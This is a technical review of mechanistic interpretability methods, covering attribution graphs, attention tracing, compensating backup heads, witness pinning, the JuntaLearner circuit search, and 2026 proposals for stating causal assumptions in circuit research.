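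With these values fixed, signals travel between features only through addition and multiplication by constants. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and the fixed weight from $s$ to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution to $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

These contributions add up exactly to the total input to $t$. For example, the graph for a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either group of starting features lowered the score for "basketball" a lot and changed the other group much less.

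The graphs don't show why the heads attended where they did. In one test, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at a second "Aunt", and the model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

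Inactive features are also missing, although their inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise lead it to say it can't answer. A backup that stays inactive until something else fails would be missing as well. The researchers suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate, which resembles the search for backups in conditional co-ablation.

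### Explaining where heads attend

Anthropic researchers partly filled the gap in attention a few months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from how a head scores a possible target. It compares the residual stream at the current position with the stream at the target. If both streams are sums of features, with activities $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $u_j$, the score is

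$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^\top W u_j),$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each pair of features therefore has its own share of the score. The researchers also record how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and output common names for aunts instead.

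Kamath and colleagues had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. They suspect the difference comes from the Hydra effect, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop, but they have not examined this in detail. If they are right, freezing attention hides a substantial response in the later heads.

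The method still explains attention scores better than it explains attention itself. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Researchers have to look for such influences by hand. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which makes the connections through MLP layers nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead uses ACC++, which identifies the signals behind each head's attention from a single run, without patching or a replacement model.

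### What does a frozen network reveal about normal use?

A frozen network shows how much each part contributed to the model's actual output, but not what the model would produce without that part, because removing it would normally change the frozen values.

These quantities can differ even in a familiar circuit. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) froze attention weights and neuron activity at their ordinary values and traced credit backwards from the output. On the IOI task, their method recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better.

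But components in the network's first layer also received a lot of credit on every prompt. To find out whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues switched to similar sentences in which no name occurs twice. Between the third and seventh layers, the established components appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the traces. The first-layer components appeared about as often as before, as if they were adding a constant. A component can therefore contribute a lot without being specific to the task. The researchers needed a second set of prompts to discover this, although their method was designed to work from one run.

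Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The tests also kept attention frozen, so this result supports the graphs less than it seems to. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are nearly certain to confirm direct connections, so the real test is whether the later, indirect effects match the graph.

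Those effects matched less well. After a change to a feature, the frozen and original models still shifted in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The sizes of the shifts differed especially, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is because layer normalization doesn't respond in the frozen model. The graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about how a model reached an answer, but predicting the result of deleting a component requires letting the rest of the network respond.

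### Pinning backups in place

Researchers can also freeze only the components that might compensate. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) call these components witnesses. They freeze each witness at its value on the starting prompt, then patch the components they want to test.

The idea comes from philosophical work on causes that have backups. In the rock-throwing case, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Similarly, pinning the backup in the earlier table raises the main head's effect from 0.2 to 1.

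For a clean prompt $a$, a corrupted prompt $a'$, a set of tested components $M$ and a set of witnesses $W$, the effect is

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

Both terms use the witnesses' clean values $W(a)$, so the witnesses cannot respond when $M$ changes. In the IOI circuit, this reverses the order of two groups of heads:

| Group | NIE when scored alone | NIE with witnesses |
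|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The reversal fits the accepted account, in which the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model. But 0.14 is still a valid measurement of the small effect someone would see after disabling the name movers in a working model, where the backups would respond. The larger number measures the effect when the backups can't respond.

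Researchers rarely know in advance which components will compensate, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices. Each draw divides the components into some to patch, some to pin and some that respond freely. For a rule $p$ that determines how often each division occurs, the score is

$$\text{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{(M,W) \sim p}\,[\text{NIE}_{M;W}].$$

The name stands for witness-integrated set effect. A draw can expose a backup by patching it along with the main component or by pinning it. To score a single component this way, the researchers compare sets of the same size that do and don't contain it. Otherwise, if a component appeared mostly in large sets, its score would partly reflect their size.

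The average can hide how much a component's effect depends on which other components are fixed, even though that dependence is the reason for averaging. In the two-head example, pinning the backup half the time gives the main head an average effect of 0.6, but no single test shows an effect of 0.6. The score also depends on the rule for choosing witnesses.

Physiologists face a similar problem and use several pressure-volume loops to help separate contractility from filling, which a single pressure reading can't do. Three loops can be enough because their corners lie close to a straight line. For any one head in GPT-2 small, the other 143 can be intact or ablated in about $10^{43}$ combinations, and researchers know of no simple curve that fits the results from all of them.

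### Learning which sets to test

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A researcher could test all of these, but the number of possible sets of any size is

$$2^{144} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{43}.$$

Testing every set would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years at a billion tests a second. Choosing witnesses for each set would add more tests.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing. It starts by giving every head the same score. At each step, it draws several sets at random, favouring heads with high scores, and patches each set. It then uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that seem to increase the damage.

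The sets start large and shrink. For GPT-2 small, the usual sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and smaller ones help identify which heads were responsible. At the end, the algorithm ranks all the heads by the gradients it recorded, and the highest-ranked ones form the circuit.

This makes the search feasible, but the search is no longer guaranteed to find the best set. A head that matters only in a rare combination could stay near the bottom of the ranking because the algorithm never tried that combination.

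### Recovering a behaviour and disabling it

The best circuit also depends on whether the researcher wants to recover a behaviour or disable it. If two heads form an OR gate, keeping either one recovers the behaviour, but disabling it requires removing both. If they form an AND gate, recovering the behaviour requires keeping both, but removing either one disables it.

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit to measure recovery, or sufficiency. Ablating the circuit itself measures necessity. *Slaying the Hydra* calls this second measure "kill" and expresses it as a fraction of the drop from ablating every candidate head.

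Removing a circuit could also disable one task by damaging machinery that many tasks use. The researchers therefore calculate

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \text{average over other tasks of } \max(0, \text{kill}).$$

If removing a circuit causes 90% of the possible drop on IOI and an average of 30% on other tasks, its net score is 0.6. A negative score means that removing the circuit damages other tasks more, on average, than its own.

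### How well does testing sets work?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each ranking, they averaged results over circuits of different sizes, giving more weight to small ones. The table shows the mean scores, where 1 is the highest possible:

| Method | Disabling (kill) | Recovering | Specificity (net) |
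|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, a gradient estimate of patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr, a learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, a refined gradient estimate | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did almost exactly as well as patching each head separately. Its larger lead in the top row comes from choosing the best of 24 to 76 settings for each model and task, so some of that lead may be due to trying many settings.

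Comparisons within the algorithm itself give better evidence for testing sets. In a statistical model that the researchers fitted to their runs, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better scores than training on single heads throughout, on every measure and in all three models. The algorithm was also faster than patching each head separately on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. It took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching.

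Pinning witnesses helped much less than one might expect from the IOI example. None of the three standard settings pinned any, and pinning all of them lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but worsened the other two scores. These results don't show that pinning witnesses misidentifies the main heads in an intact model, because in the tests every unpatched component can respond. A ranking learned with the backups pinned therefore estimates a different effect from the one the tests measure.

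MAttr, which learns by keeping a set of components and patching everything else, beat JuntaLearner's standard settings on recovery in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner, which patches the set itself, did better on disabling in 12 and on specificity in 13. Each method tended to do best on the measure it was trained for. On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the best methods at disabling four of the five tasks, but on three tasks its circuits did more damage elsewhere. Its circuits for different tasks shared many of the same heads.

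MAttr's recovery scores also rose earlier on a separate public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task. Its lead was larger on a measure that rewards circuits for outperforming the intact model, but JuntaLearner did far better on one that penalizes any departure from the intact model. A circuit may outperform the intact model simply because it leaves out components that normally suppress the answer, so doing so is weak evidence that the circuit is a faithful explanation.

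### Do different tasks have different circuits?

Specificity is a wider problem for circuits than these comparisons suggest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples of each task and selected the highest-scoring 10% of components on each example. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of the examples.

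They built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and separately from single MLP neurons. With EAP-IG, the circuits of heads and layers were highly consistent. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected on a single example, compared with only 3.9% for neurons.

Li and Subramani measured specificity by comparing a task's loss of accuracy when they ablated its own circuit with its average loss when they ablated other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with EAP-IG and 5.4 points more with another method, RelP. Neuron circuits were much more specific, even though few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

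For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number and mix of components. A researcher who ran only this comparison might conclude that she had found the mechanism for one task, when she had mostly found components needed for every task.

Shared MLP layers explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* left MLP layers out of its tests of disabling and specificity because, in GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone on IOI prompts disabled every task. Its specificity scores therefore describe only attention heads.

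The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. When the components were attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%. This disagreement between methods shows that a single automated search is weak evidence for a particular circuit. The model may still have a stable circuit, because both methods estimate patching effects instead of measuring them directly.

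### Should researchers have to state their assumptions?

Several proposals from 2026 would require authors to state exactly what their experiments measure. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the kinds of change they will make to the network and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish between. For instance, ablating a circuit can show that the model's behaviour changes on the tested prompts, but it can't rule out that another circuit would explain the result equally well.

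Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical requirements. Researchers would define each score $Y$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as an average over a stated distribution $D$ of prompts and a stated distribution $\Pi$ of interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\, I \sim \Pi}[Y(X, I)].$$

They would then report how uncertain their estimate is. With the simplest method, 738 random tests are enough to estimate $\theta$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Asiaee also provides bounds that remain valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they are satisfied. But a narrow margin of error would not make the question a good one. For a score averaged over witnesses, $\Pi$ would include the rule for choosing them, so readers could see that changing the rule changes the question.

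In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a rule for publication. A paper would have to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. It would also list the assumptions under which the evidence identifies the cause and, for each core assumption, either test it, show how its failure would affect the result, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, the paper would discuss how its conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

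Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None of the ten directly tested whether its causal claim could be false. Five supported a causal claim with a measure, such as the effect of an ablation, without explaining why the measure identified the cause.

A second audit of 30 papers again recorded no dedicated section, but this adds little because its two coders read only abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The smaller audit is better evidence about its ten papers, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and only one person coded them, so it can't show how common the problem is.

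Their treatment of the IOI study also shows why partial disclosure is hard to judge. They fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the possibility that patching activates parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues had not listed the absence of such responses as an assumption, but they had tested for them and reported the backup name movers they found.

Lin and Liu recognise that a required section could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to reject perfunctory lists. A more serious objection, which Joshi and colleagues raise themselves, is that researchers don't need guarantees about causes if their methods work. They note that chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a network, and that researchers can make a language model refuse requests by changing its activations.

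The objection is convincing when the test matches the use. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour on a known type of prompt can try an ablation and see whether it works. The objection is less convincing when researchers expect the result to hold on new prompts, because circuits that pass one set of tests can fail when the inputs change, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The objection also doesn't justify a claim about how the model normally works. For example, a researcher who concludes from the small loss after ablating the name movers that those heads hardly mattered must assume that nothing else had taken over.
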